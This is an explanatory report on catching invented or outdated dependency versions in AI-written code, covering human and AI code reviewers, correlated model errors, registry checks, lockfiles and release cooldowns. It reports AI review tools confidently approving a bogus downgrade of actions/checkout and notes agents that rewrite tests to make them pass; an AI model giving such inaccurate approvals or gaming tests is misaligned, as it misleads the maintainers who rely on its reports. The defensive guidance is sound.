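None of these experiments measures how often reviewers catch a wrong library version. Tang and colleagues planted errors in logic or wrong values. Kaufman and colleagues used assertions about short functions, and Wen and colleagues self-contained puzzles. Singh and colleagues varied the label and the complexity of the code, not the type of fault. Outdated information is a familiar problem for people who program with AI. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 76% of the 116 survey respondents said they had received outdated answers stated with confidence.

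The missing evidence matters because people find version errors differently from logic errors. A reviewer can find a logic error by reasoning if the code and task description contain all the information she needs. She can't deduce from the code whether a version exists, but she can look it up in seconds. The table compares the zoo example with the errors in the example pull request.

| Fault | Can reasoning find it? | Can a lookup find it? |
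|---|---|---|
| A lion with feathers | Yes | Unnecessary |
| `opencv-python==4.8.0` | No | Yes, in PyPI's list of releases |
| `requests==2.31.0` | No | Yes, on PyPI for its age and in OSV for known vulnerabilities |
| Chained assignment with `pandas>=2` | Only if the reviewer knows the rules of pandas 3 | Partly: the documentation gives the rule, but the reviewer must connect it to the line |
| Invented package, name unregistered | No | Yes, by searching PyPI |
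| Invented package, name registered by an attacker | Rarely | Not by its existence alone, though its age and history may look suspicious |

Results for logic errors could therefore overstate or understate how well reviewers catch invented library versions. They overstate it if the reviewer never leaves the diff. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, people who recognised a wrong assertion spent an average of 26 seconds longer on it than people who accepted one. Thinking about `opencv-python==4.8.0` for another 26 seconds wouldn't show whether that version exists, but checking PyPI for the same time normally would.

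A reviewer who judges a version number by its appearance may also approve an invented one or reject a real one. OpenCV 4.8.0 looks like a real package version but doesn't exist as one. Version 26.7.0 of the MySQL connector is real, although it looks wrong because it follows the 9 series.

Knowing that a model wrote the code could direct reviewers' attention to the wrong place. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants thought that Copilot was weak at logic but good at details. One said, "Humans are more error-prone than Copilot when it comes to details", and planned to concentrate on the logic. The informed group also spent 28% less time reading the instructions, which contained some of the values they needed to check. Concentrating on logic may be sensible for ordinary code, but version numbers are the kind of detail that a model gets wrong when it can't look them up.

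The results for logic errors underestimate how many invented versions a reviewer would catch if she looked up every new one. She doesn't need to understand the program, because the registry shows whether a release exists. She also usually has little to look up, about one package per agent pull request in Singla and colleagues' data. The share of invented versions that reviewers catch would then depend mostly on how often they check, and very little on their skill.

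An experiment could test whether reviewers check version numbers by mixing invented, outdated and current versions in otherwise sound pull requests and recording who opens the registry. Reviewers would need web access, which Tang and colleagues did not allow. The experiment should also include genuine versions that look odd, to measure how often reviewers reject a good release because they don't recognise it. Comparing a general AI label with a specific warning about version numbers would show whether either makes reviewers look the versions up.

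## Using a second model as reviewer

A team whose reviewers rarely open the registry can have a second model review each pull request. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, Copilot code review does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations already run it on every pull request.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

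At first, Copilot's reviewer worked mainly from the diff. In April 2025, GitHub (2025) extended it to all of each changed file. It now works as an agent that fetches other files from the repository, reads linked issues and pull requests, and keeps notes from earlier reviews. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) added support for `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions for agents. GitHub's March article doesn't list a package registry among the reviewer's sources.

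The reviewer returns comments on particular lines, often with a replacement the developer can apply with a click. Copilot leaves about five comments per review on average, and none in 29% of reviews.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied what developers did with 54,713 such comments in 341 Python repositories. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked its thread resolved.

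| Reviewer | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |
| All | 54,713 | 71.4% |

These figures are only a rough guide to how useful the comments were, because a developer can close a thread without changing any code. The age of the comments is also unclear. The paper says it covers pull requests created up to December 2023, which must be a mistake, since GitHub only started building Copilot's reviewer in 2024.

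Developers accepted about 67% of comments on bugs and 74% of those on documentation, naming and structure. These figures use a slightly different count, which leaves out threads closed by an AI. The paper doesn't give a rate for comments about libraries. Developers accepted 76% of comments that included a ready-made replacement, compared with 65% of those without one, which may be partly because such comments are easier to act on, whether or not they are right.

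Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions to find out why the other comments stayed open. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. Another 112 concerned something the developers had done on purpose, and in 67 the reviewer was wrong. In one of those, it warned that the change had removed Java setup steps that had never existed. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply, so the reasons for ignoring most of them are unknown.

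### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The best recent figures come from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the rest it was found only afterwards. The AI reviewer got the repository, the diff, the title and the description, and had to list its findings in order of severity. Three other models judged whether any of the top five findings matched the known bug.

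| Model | Caught by people before merge | Found only after merge | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |

Averaged over both groups, the best result rose from 48% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 72% with Claude Opus 5, released about five months later. Much of that gain came from longer lists of findings. If you count only the first finding in each review, the result rose from 36% to 42%. Longer lists also take more time to read, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the extra findings were false alarms.

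An older benchmark reports worse results. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests with a known defect, and the best found about a third. The difference between the benchmarks is mostly due to the choice of models and bugs. GPT-5 mini found 34% of the defects in this benchmark and 33% of the after-merge bugs in the newer one.

Pereira and colleagues also had models judge whether each comment was useful. The models rated 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8% of the known defects.

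Neither benchmark measures how well AI reviewers check dependencies, and nobody seems to have published such a figure. Yang and colleagues left out human comments on files other than source code, which probably removed most remarks about manifests from the before-merge group. The AI reviewers they tested had more trouble with bugs that weren't visible in the diff. On two large private codebases, where such bugs were more common, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Some failures came from not knowing how an external library behaves, which also makes the stock-figure line in the example pull request hard to judge.

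### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps most if it catches what the first one misses. For example, if two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults and their mistakes are independent, 4% of the faults (20% × 20%) get past both.

If some faults are hard for both, their misses coincide more often. Both can't miss more than *m*, so the overlap can exceed *m*² by at most *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation *r* is the fraction of this maximum that actually occurs, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers that always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is then:

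*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

For two reviewers that each miss 20%, this gives:

| Correlation | Faults both miss | Chance that the second misses a fault the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many faults get past both reviewers as would if their misses were independent. The second reviewer still cuts the share of missed faults from 20% to 12%.

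In Yang and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they hadn't. This works out to a correlation of about 0.17 between the model's misses and the humans', so the model was a fairly independent check on them. The real correlation is probably higher, because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

Adding more models helped much less. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 57% of the bugs. Pooling its review with those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 raised this to 60%, at about three and a half times the cost. Three separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol did just as well (61%). If the three different models had missed bugs independently, together they should have found about 90%.

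Shared blind spots probably explain only part of that shortfall. Another agent merged the three reviews into a list hardly longer than a single review, so it may have dropped some correct findings. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list worked better (63%) than either kind of pooling and cost slightly less than its normal review.

Research on other tasks also finds that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors also overlapped when models of different kinds and from different companies graded answers.

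### Why library versions are a bad case for a second model

The two models' mistakes are likely to overlap more on library versions than on ordinary bugs, at least if the reviewer relies on memory. Models from different companies invent some of the same package names, and Wang and colleagues found in PinTrace that they also favour the same old versions.

A second model is unlikely to flag a line that it would have written itself. The faults it has to catch are also the ones the first model produced, not a random sample. Using a different company's model may not help much, because it was probably trained on largely the same documentation and manifests.

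This is an inference from what models write, since PinTrace didn't ask them to review each other's choices. A model may flag a version it would have written itself, especially if the prompt asks about versions.

Agreement between two models can be mistaken for confirmation that the code is correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models agree, nothing gets flagged, and their agreement doesn't show whether they are both right or share a mistake. AI review of AI-written code is becoming more common. Since August, Copilot has been able to automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026).

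### Rejecting a release because it is new

A reviewer model can also reject a real version because it was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. DeepSeek did something similar while writing code, when it treated the versions that YUL suggested as doubtful.

The best documented case is a one-line pull request from March 2026, *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version* (justin808, 2026). A workflow file in an open-source project used `actions/checkout@v6`. The pull request changed this to `v4`, on the grounds that version 6 "does not exist". Three AI tools commented:

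- Cursor's Bugbot summarised the change as replacing a "non-existent" version.
- Greptile called `v4` the latest major version, found no issues and gave the change its top confidence score of 5 out of 5.
- Claude called it a "straightforward, correct fix".

Version 6 did exist. Nearly four months earlier, in November, Dependabot had proposed that another project upgrade from version 5 to 6 (GitHub, 2025). Relax-and-Recover's *Bump actions/checkout from 5.0.1 to 6.0.2* (2026) shows that Dependabot was offering version 6.0.2 by 1 February. So the "fix" moved the project back two major versions, and the maintainer merged it the next day. The only test mentioned in the pull request checked the file's formatting.

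The harm was probably small, because `v4` still worked. But the same mistake with a security release would reintroduce a known vulnerability despite three approvals.

Old training data may not be the whole explanation, because the pull request's description said that version 6 didn't exist, and the tools may simply have repeated it. Yang and colleagues saw this happen in a task from Selenium, a browser-testing project, where every model approved a condition that didn't do what the description and a code comment said it should. Either way, the three matching reviews were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because all three tools had read the same false statement.

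In June 2025, a user reported a similar error in *FALSE BUG*, a post on Cursor's forum. Bugbot had flagged the name of a newly released Anthropic model because "Claude 4" supposedly didn't exist. The user guessed that Bugbot ran on an older model and that its prompt didn't include the date. A program that calls an outside service depends on such names much as it depends on packages.

Two cases are too few to show how often reviewers reject new releases. Developers who accept the advice may find the error hard to notice, because the older version usually installs and passes the tests.

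### A reviewer that looks versions up

Giving the reviewer access to the registry remedies both kinds of mistake. It can then reject `opencv-python==4.8.0` because PyPI has no such release, and accept `actions/checkout@v6` because GitHub lists it. The reviewer's answer no longer depends on the training data it shares with the author, so most of the correlation between their errors disappears too. Both models could still query the same faulty source, such as the outdated Maven index that misled DeepSeek.

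A model is well suited to this work, which human reviewers could also do but seldom have time for. It can check the fortieth line of a manifest as carefully as the first, look up each version in OSV, and read the release notes for every major upgrade. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3, and a few registry queries would add very little to either.

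Good reviewers already gather outside evidence sometimes. In one task, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages to test whether a video downloader could still read them, and found that the downloader failed on most of the pages tested. In another, it installed Microsoft's development tools and built part of a project to prove that a file was missing from the result. Such cases were unusual, because the agents mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps involved running code.

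A lookup also settles some questions better than others. In Yang and colleagues' study, the reviewer opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs but identified the bug in only 56%. That gap shouldn't matter much for an invented version, because the result from the registry needs little interpretation. It matters more for the pandas line, where the reviewer has to apply the documentation to the code.

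Agarwal and colleagues report that some practitioners argue AI reviewers can replace human ones. Yang and colleagues consider this acceptable only for narrow changes with little at stake. Adding a dependency is often not such a change, though it can look like one.

A team can use `AGENTS.md` to instruct the reviewer to look up every new version, but the reviewer may not always do it. Requiring the release date and a link to the registry page for each new version would help, because a missing link would show that the reviewer had skipped the lookup. In the `actions/checkout` case, the list of releases would have shown version 6 at the top.

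## Checks that do not depend on what the reviewer knows

A registry lookup returns the same result whether or not the person who runs it understands the code. The table lists ten checks in the order a team would normally run them. The team can run the first three before installing the new packages.

| Check | Compares | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registry lookup | Name and version with the registry's list | Invented packages and versions | Invented names that an attacker has registered | Seconds per package |
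| 2. Release date and publisher | The release with the package's history | Old releases, abandoned packages, suspiciously new ones | Releases from a hijacked account | A minute or two per package |
| 3. Vulnerability scan | Versions with a database of known flaws | Known vulnerabilities | Flaws that nobody has published | Little once automated, plus some irrelevant alerts |
| 4. Lockfile with checksums | Each download with the recorded file | Later changes to what gets installed | Anything already bad when recorded | A new lockfile for every update |
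| 5. Clean installation | The manifest with an empty environment | Invented versions, conflicts, undeclared packages | Anything that installs | Minutes of CI time |
| 6. Type check | Calls with the installed API | Removed functions, renamed parameters | Changed behaviour | Setup and some false alarms |
| 7. Warnings as errors | Running code with the library's list of discouraged uses | Calls that will soon break or already do nothing | Silent changes, lines that never run | Clearing unrelated warnings |
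| 8. Tests from the requirement | Results with what the task asked for | Wrong results, whatever the cause | Untested cases, wrong requirements | Time to write them |
| 9. Before-and-after comparison | Results under two library versions | Silent changes in behaviour | Faults that both versions share | Two environments and realistic data |
| 10. Gradual release | The new program with the old one in real use | Failures that only real use triggers | Wrong results that nobody monitors | Monitoring and a way to go back |

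### Before installing anything

pip's documentation gives a command that lists a package's releases:

```
python -m pip index versions opencv-python
```

The list includes 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76 but not 4.8.0. The command ends with an error if the name is unregistered. By default, it leaves out releases that don't support the Python version in use, so on Python 3.10 it shows no pandas 3. Adding `--ignore-requires-python` includes them, which keeps a reviewer from mistaking a real release for an invented one. The npm equivalent is `npm view react versions`.

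A package's page on PyPI shows its release dates and maintainers, and `npm view react time` lists the release dates of the npm package `react`. An old release is a reason to ask why the agent chose it. A package that first appeared last month under a name that sounds established deserves more suspicion.

A familiar publisher is weaker evidence, because an attacker can take over the publisher's account. In September 2025, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, an attacker phished one npm maintainer's login and used the account to publish malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and about a dozen other popular packages. npm has since added an optional safeguard that requires a maintainer to approve a release with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026).

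For the vulnerability scan, `pip-audit -r requirements.txt` checks a Python project and `npm audit` a JavaScript one. GitHub can also run a scan on every pull request. Its dependency review action compares the packages before and after the change and reports an error if a new one has a known vulnerability, as GitHub's *About dependency review* explains. This workflow file is adapted from GitHub's example:

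```
name: Dependency review
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  dependency-review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: actions/dependency-review-action@v4
        with:
          fail-on-severity: moderate
```

Look up the action versions before copying the file. The example uses `actions/checkout@v6`, although version 7 is out.

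The severity setting also determines which flaws fail the check. An example in GitHub's *configure dependency review action* sets it to `critical`, which would let through flaws such as CVE-2024-35195 in Requests, rated moderate. A failed check doesn't prevent merging unless the team makes it required, according to GitHub's *customize dependency review action*. Because the action examines only what a pull request changes, the team needs separate alerts for flaws that become public after the merge.

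Indirect dependencies need the same checks. This command prints every package and version that pip would install, without installing them:

```
python -m pip install --dry-run --ignore-installed \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The `--only-binary` option makes pip refuse packages that come only as source code. Without it, pip may run a source package's code to determine the package's dependencies, even in a dry run.

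### Locking and installing the packages

A lockfile with checksums makes sure that later installations use the same files. In a Python requirements file, an entry with a checksum looks like this:

```
requests==2.34.2 \
    --hash=sha256:<checksum>
```

With the option `--require-hashes`, pip rejects any file whose checksum doesn't match the one recorded in the project. According to pip's *Secure installs*, every package, including indirect dependencies, then needs an exact version and a checksum, because an attacker could use a single unchecked entry. The checksums must be in the project's own file. PyPI supplies one with each download, but someone who can replace the download might replace that checksum too. Writing the versions and checksums by hand is impractical, so most teams generate the lockfile with a tool such as `uv`.

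npm writes checksums into `package-lock.json` automatically. In CI, the right command is `npm ci`, which stops with an error if the lockfile and `package.json` disagree, according to npm's documentation. `npm install` would update the lockfile instead.

Checksums protect against changes made after the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in January 2026. A harmless script named a package without specifying a version. At review time, the package either didn't exist or was harmless. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the next run would install it without any change to the script. The paper calls the attack undetectable at review. That is true if the package exists and is harmless, but a registry lookup would reveal a missing package. A lockfile blocks the later version in both cases.

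The next check is to install everything in an empty environment:

```
python -m venv check
check/bin/python -m pip install --require-hashes \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The environment has to be empty because `pip install` normally keeps a version that is already installed, as pip's documentation notes. On a machine that has pandas 2, the entry `pandas>=2` changes nothing, so the developer doesn't test the code with pandas 3. The Python version should match production. The machine shouldn't hold passwords or access keys, since a malicious package that has passed the earlier checks can now run its code.

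### Whether the code fits the installed versions

A type checker such as mypy should run inside this new environment, so that it reads the API of the installed release. Some libraries publish their type information as a separate package, which can describe a different version from the one installed. The checker may then accept a call that fails or reject one that works.

Python hides many deprecation warnings by default. The following commands turn every warning into an error, for a script and for a test suite:

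```
python -W error photos.py
python -m pytest -W error
```

Under pandas 3, the first command stops at the line that sets negative stock to zero, before the script saves the file. Many projects use the narrower setting `-W error::DeprecationWarning` to avoid irrelevant errors. That setting would miss this line because pandas gives chained assignment its own warning category. The broad setting also stops on warnings from libraries the team doesn't control, so somebody has to add exceptions for those.

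Neither check helps with the two-line version of the mistake, which gives no warning. A test based on the requirement does. The requirement is that negative stock becomes zero. If the agent moves the stock rule into a function called `clean_stock`, the test is short:

```
import pandas as pd
from stock import clean_stock

def test_negative_stock_becomes_zero():
    products = pd.DataFrame({"stock": [5, -2, 7]})
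    result = clean_stock(products)
    assert list(result["stock"]) == [5, 0, 7]
```

The person who writes this test doesn't need to know about chained assignment. The test runs the real library, so it fails under pandas 3 even if the author and the reviewer expect pandas 2 behavior and the agent wrote code for it.

The expected values should come from the task description and be written down before anyone looks at the agent's code. Otherwise the test may just record what the code does. A second model can write the tests if it gets only the description, although it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the first one did. Concrete numbers also make the test easier to review. Programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues accepted about half of the wrong assertions, but anyone who works in the shop can confirm that 5, −2 and 7 should become 5, 0 and 7.

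If nobody knows what the right result is, a team can still find out whether a library upgrade changes it. For the pandas range, this takes two environments:

```
python -m venv old
old/bin/python -m pip install "pandas>=2,<3"
python -m venv new
new/bin/python -m pip install "pandas>=3,<4"
```

The team then runs the same code in both, each with its own copy of `products.csv`, and compares the two output files, which differ wherever the stock was negative. The comparison would also reveal the rows that `groupby` drops and the dates that become a thousand times smaller.

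The comparison doesn't show which result is correct, and it reveals a difference only if the input triggers one. A product table without negative stock would produce two identical files. Output that contains timestamps or random numbers will differ on every run, so the team has to filter those values out first.

Some failures appear only in real use, as with Spotify's library upgrade. For a web service, a team can send a small share of traffic to the new version and compare error rates before moving the rest. The team must keep the old lockfile so that it can go back. For a nightly script, the team can write the new version's results to a separate file for a few days and compare them with the old ones.

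Gradual release does little against a malicious package, which can steal the keys on the first machine it reaches. It also won't catch wrong results unless somebody measures them. For example, the error rate stays at zero even if 1% of shops show negative stock.

### The example pull request

For each fault in the example pull request, the table shows which of the ten checks catches it first. The last column shows which later check would catch the fault if the team skipped that check.

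| Fault | First check that stops it | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package, name unregistered | Registry lookup | Clean installation |
| Invented package, name registered by an attacker | Release date and publisher, if they look suspicious | Vulnerability scan, if the database lists the malware |
| `opencv-python==4.8.0` | Registry lookup | Clean installation |
| `requests==2.31.0` | Vulnerability scan, after the release date has raised the question | None |
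| Chained assignment with `pandas>=2` | Warnings as errors | Test from the requirement, or comparison of pandas 2 and 3 |

Only the vulnerability scan reliably catches the old Requests version, because that version installs and works. A team that can automate only one more check should therefore probably choose the scan, since most projects already run installation and tests, which catch many of the other faults.

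The attacker's package is the hardest to stop. A new package with one release and an unknown publisher looks suspicious, but so do many legitimate packages. Removing the dependency may be easier than proving it is safe.

The checks have to run again after each repair. Changing the OpenCV pin to `4.8.0.76`, for example, lets it pass the lookup but may lead the agent to add `numpy<2`, which also needs checking.

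### The newest release or a few days' wait

Experts disagree about which real version to choose. Sharma and colleagues want agents to always use the latest release, because older ones still have flaws that newer ones have fixed. They cite a 2015 study by Cox and colleagues in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. Part of that difference may come from other weaknesses in neglected projects. Sharma and colleagues also quote a guide to AI coding assistants from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, which recommends telling the agent to "prefer the latest stable release".

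The argument for waiting is that the newest release may be malicious. The harmful versions of `chalk` and `debug` were online for about two hours, long enough for an update bot to propose them. According to a review cited by GitHub of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, a waiting period could have kept out most of the malicious releases that were quickly withdrawn. Since July 2026, Dependabot has proposed releases only once they are at least three days old, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

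Package managers have added similar settings. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes those in Python and Ruby tools, including pip, which added one in January 2026, and Bundler, which added one in June. mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* and JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* list the settings for JavaScript.

| Tool | Setting | Unit | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
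| Dependabot | `default-days`, under `cooldown` | Days | 3 |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to=P3D` | Days | Off |
| npm | `min-release-age` | Days | Off |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | Minutes | 1,440 (one day) from version 11 |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | Minutes | One day in recent versions |

A value of 7 means seven days in npm but seven minutes in pnpm, so it is easy to set the wrong value. Such mistakes are easily overlooked because everything still installs.

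In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, before the three-day default, 135 of them (9%) set a waiting period. The most common choice was seven days, at 64% of the settings with a general delay. They also found one project that had no waiting period because it had written `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`.

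Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 cases with a known motive. In 43 of those, the project was responding to a warning from a security tool such as zizmor, which checks GitHub workflows. Seven days may therefore be popular as much because tools suggest it as because of anyone's analysis. Tanaka and colleagues say their study doesn't show whether three days, seven days or any other period is best.

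The two positions are largely compatible, because a team can delay routine updates and install security fixes at once. Dependabot works this way only if the team has switched on its security updates, as GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns. pip's *User Guide* notes that pip's filter also delays security fixes and advises using it with a vulnerability scanner. When the scanner reports a flaw, the team can use the option `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` to override a waiting period set in pip's configuration.

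New releases that fix no published flaw remain in dispute. Waiting three days for them seems a minor drawback. As He, Vasilescu and Kästner argue in *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), many known vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do harm immediately. The main risk of waiting is that maintainers sometimes release a fix before they publish the flaw, so the bot delays it like a routine update.

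Waiting periods prolong the use of outdated versions, as Sharma and colleagues object, but only by a few days, while the versions that models write from memory are often years old. If an agent pins the newest release that is at least three days old, YUL will block that release whenever a newer one exists. A team that wants both YUL and a waiting period would have to change YUL's definition of "latest" to account for the wait.

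Waiting also works better against some attacks than others. GitHub's examples are hijacked releases of popular packages, which people notice within hours. In a 2020 study by Ohm and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Detection may have become faster since then, but a package under an invented name has few users to notice anything, and an attacker can upload it months before a model suggests it. A three-day wait therefore gives little protection against slopsquatting. GitHub acknowledges that waiting also fails against hidden backdoors that stay inactive for a long time.

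### Pins, ranges and lockfiles

Pinning is another way to keep out a malicious update. He et al. tested how well this works in npm by simulating which dependencies each of a large sample of packages and GitHub projects would have installed at five points over a year. They then repeated the simulation with every direct dependency pinned. The table gives averages per project.

| Measure | Original manifest | All direct dependencies pinned |
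|---|---|---|
| Dependency entries that accept new releases | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30 | 25 |
| Packages with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning hardly reduced the number of places where a malicious update could get in. Most packages in a project are indirect dependencies, and other people set the acceptable versions of those in their own manifests.

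In projects with about 500 or more packages, pinning even made things worse. If two packages both need a third, npm tries to find one version that suits both. A pin can make this impossible, so npm installs two versions, each of which may bring in further packages with their own version ranges. Python's pip allows only one version, so the pin would cause a conflict instead.

The study probably overstates the downsides of pinning for a careful team, because it pinned each package to the lowest version its range allowed and assumed that nobody updated it all year. Those conditions are harsh for pinning in general, but fairly close to what happens when an agent writes an old version number and nobody revisits it.

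*Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies* (Rahman, Marley and colleagues, 2025) compared pins and ranges in npm, PyPI and Cargo. Ranges that allow any later version, such as `>=5.0.0`, were the least likely to leave a dependency outdated. Ranges that stay within a major series, such as `>=8.3.5,<9`, were the least likely to leave it vulnerable. These ranges were also the most common type among outdated or vulnerable dependencies. The likely explanation is that they are very common overall, partly because `npm install` writes them by default.

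For an application, a lockfile removes much of the need to choose between pins and ranges. The manifest can contain a range such as `pandas>=3,<4`, which states what the code supports, while the lockfile fixes the exact versions. A bot then proposes updates after the waiting period, and each update goes through the same checks. He et al. recommend committing the lockfile to the repository, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their data did.

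Lockfiles work less well for libraries, because npm ignores a library's lockfile when another project installs it. Library maintainers therefore have to choose their version ranges carefully and test both ends of them. Maintainers who declare a range such as `pandas>=2` are promising that their code works with pandas 2 and pandas 3, but the stock script does not work with both.

### What automation leaves to people

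None of these checks can determine whether a dependency is worth having. In the example, the invented package supplies a function that sharpens the photos, but OpenCV, which the script already uses, can do that too. Shrinking the photos may not require sharpening at all, in which case the best fix is to delete the line. Even a sound package brings updates, alerts and further dependencies for as long as the project uses it, so reviewers should ask whether the project needs the package before checking whether the version is right.

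They also cannot determine whether the requirement is right. A stock figure of −2 may be a mistake, or it may mean that the shop has sold two items it still has to order. If so, setting it to zero loses track of two customers. The test above would still pass, because its author took the expected values from the same requirement. Someone who knows how the shop records its orders has to say which it is, and that person may not be a programmer.

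People also have to decide which changes should wait for someone who understands them. A reviewer can reasonably approve code she only partly understands if the checks pass, a mistake would soon be visible, and the team could easily undo the change. A new web page layout usually meets these conditions, but code that handles logins, payments or encryption usually doesn't, because it can appear to work for months while someone exploits it. The same applies if the agent has replaced a real library with its own substitute or changed a test to make it pass.

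Teams can automate part of this sorting. On GitHub, the `CODEOWNERS` file assigns people to files, and a repository can require their approval before anyone merges a change to `requirements.txt` or the payment code. But reviewers can't identify every risky change by its file name. The stock script is short, easy to read, and touches no passwords or payments. It should still wait for someone who knows the data, because it overwrites `products.csv`, and without a backup nobody can recover the original figures.
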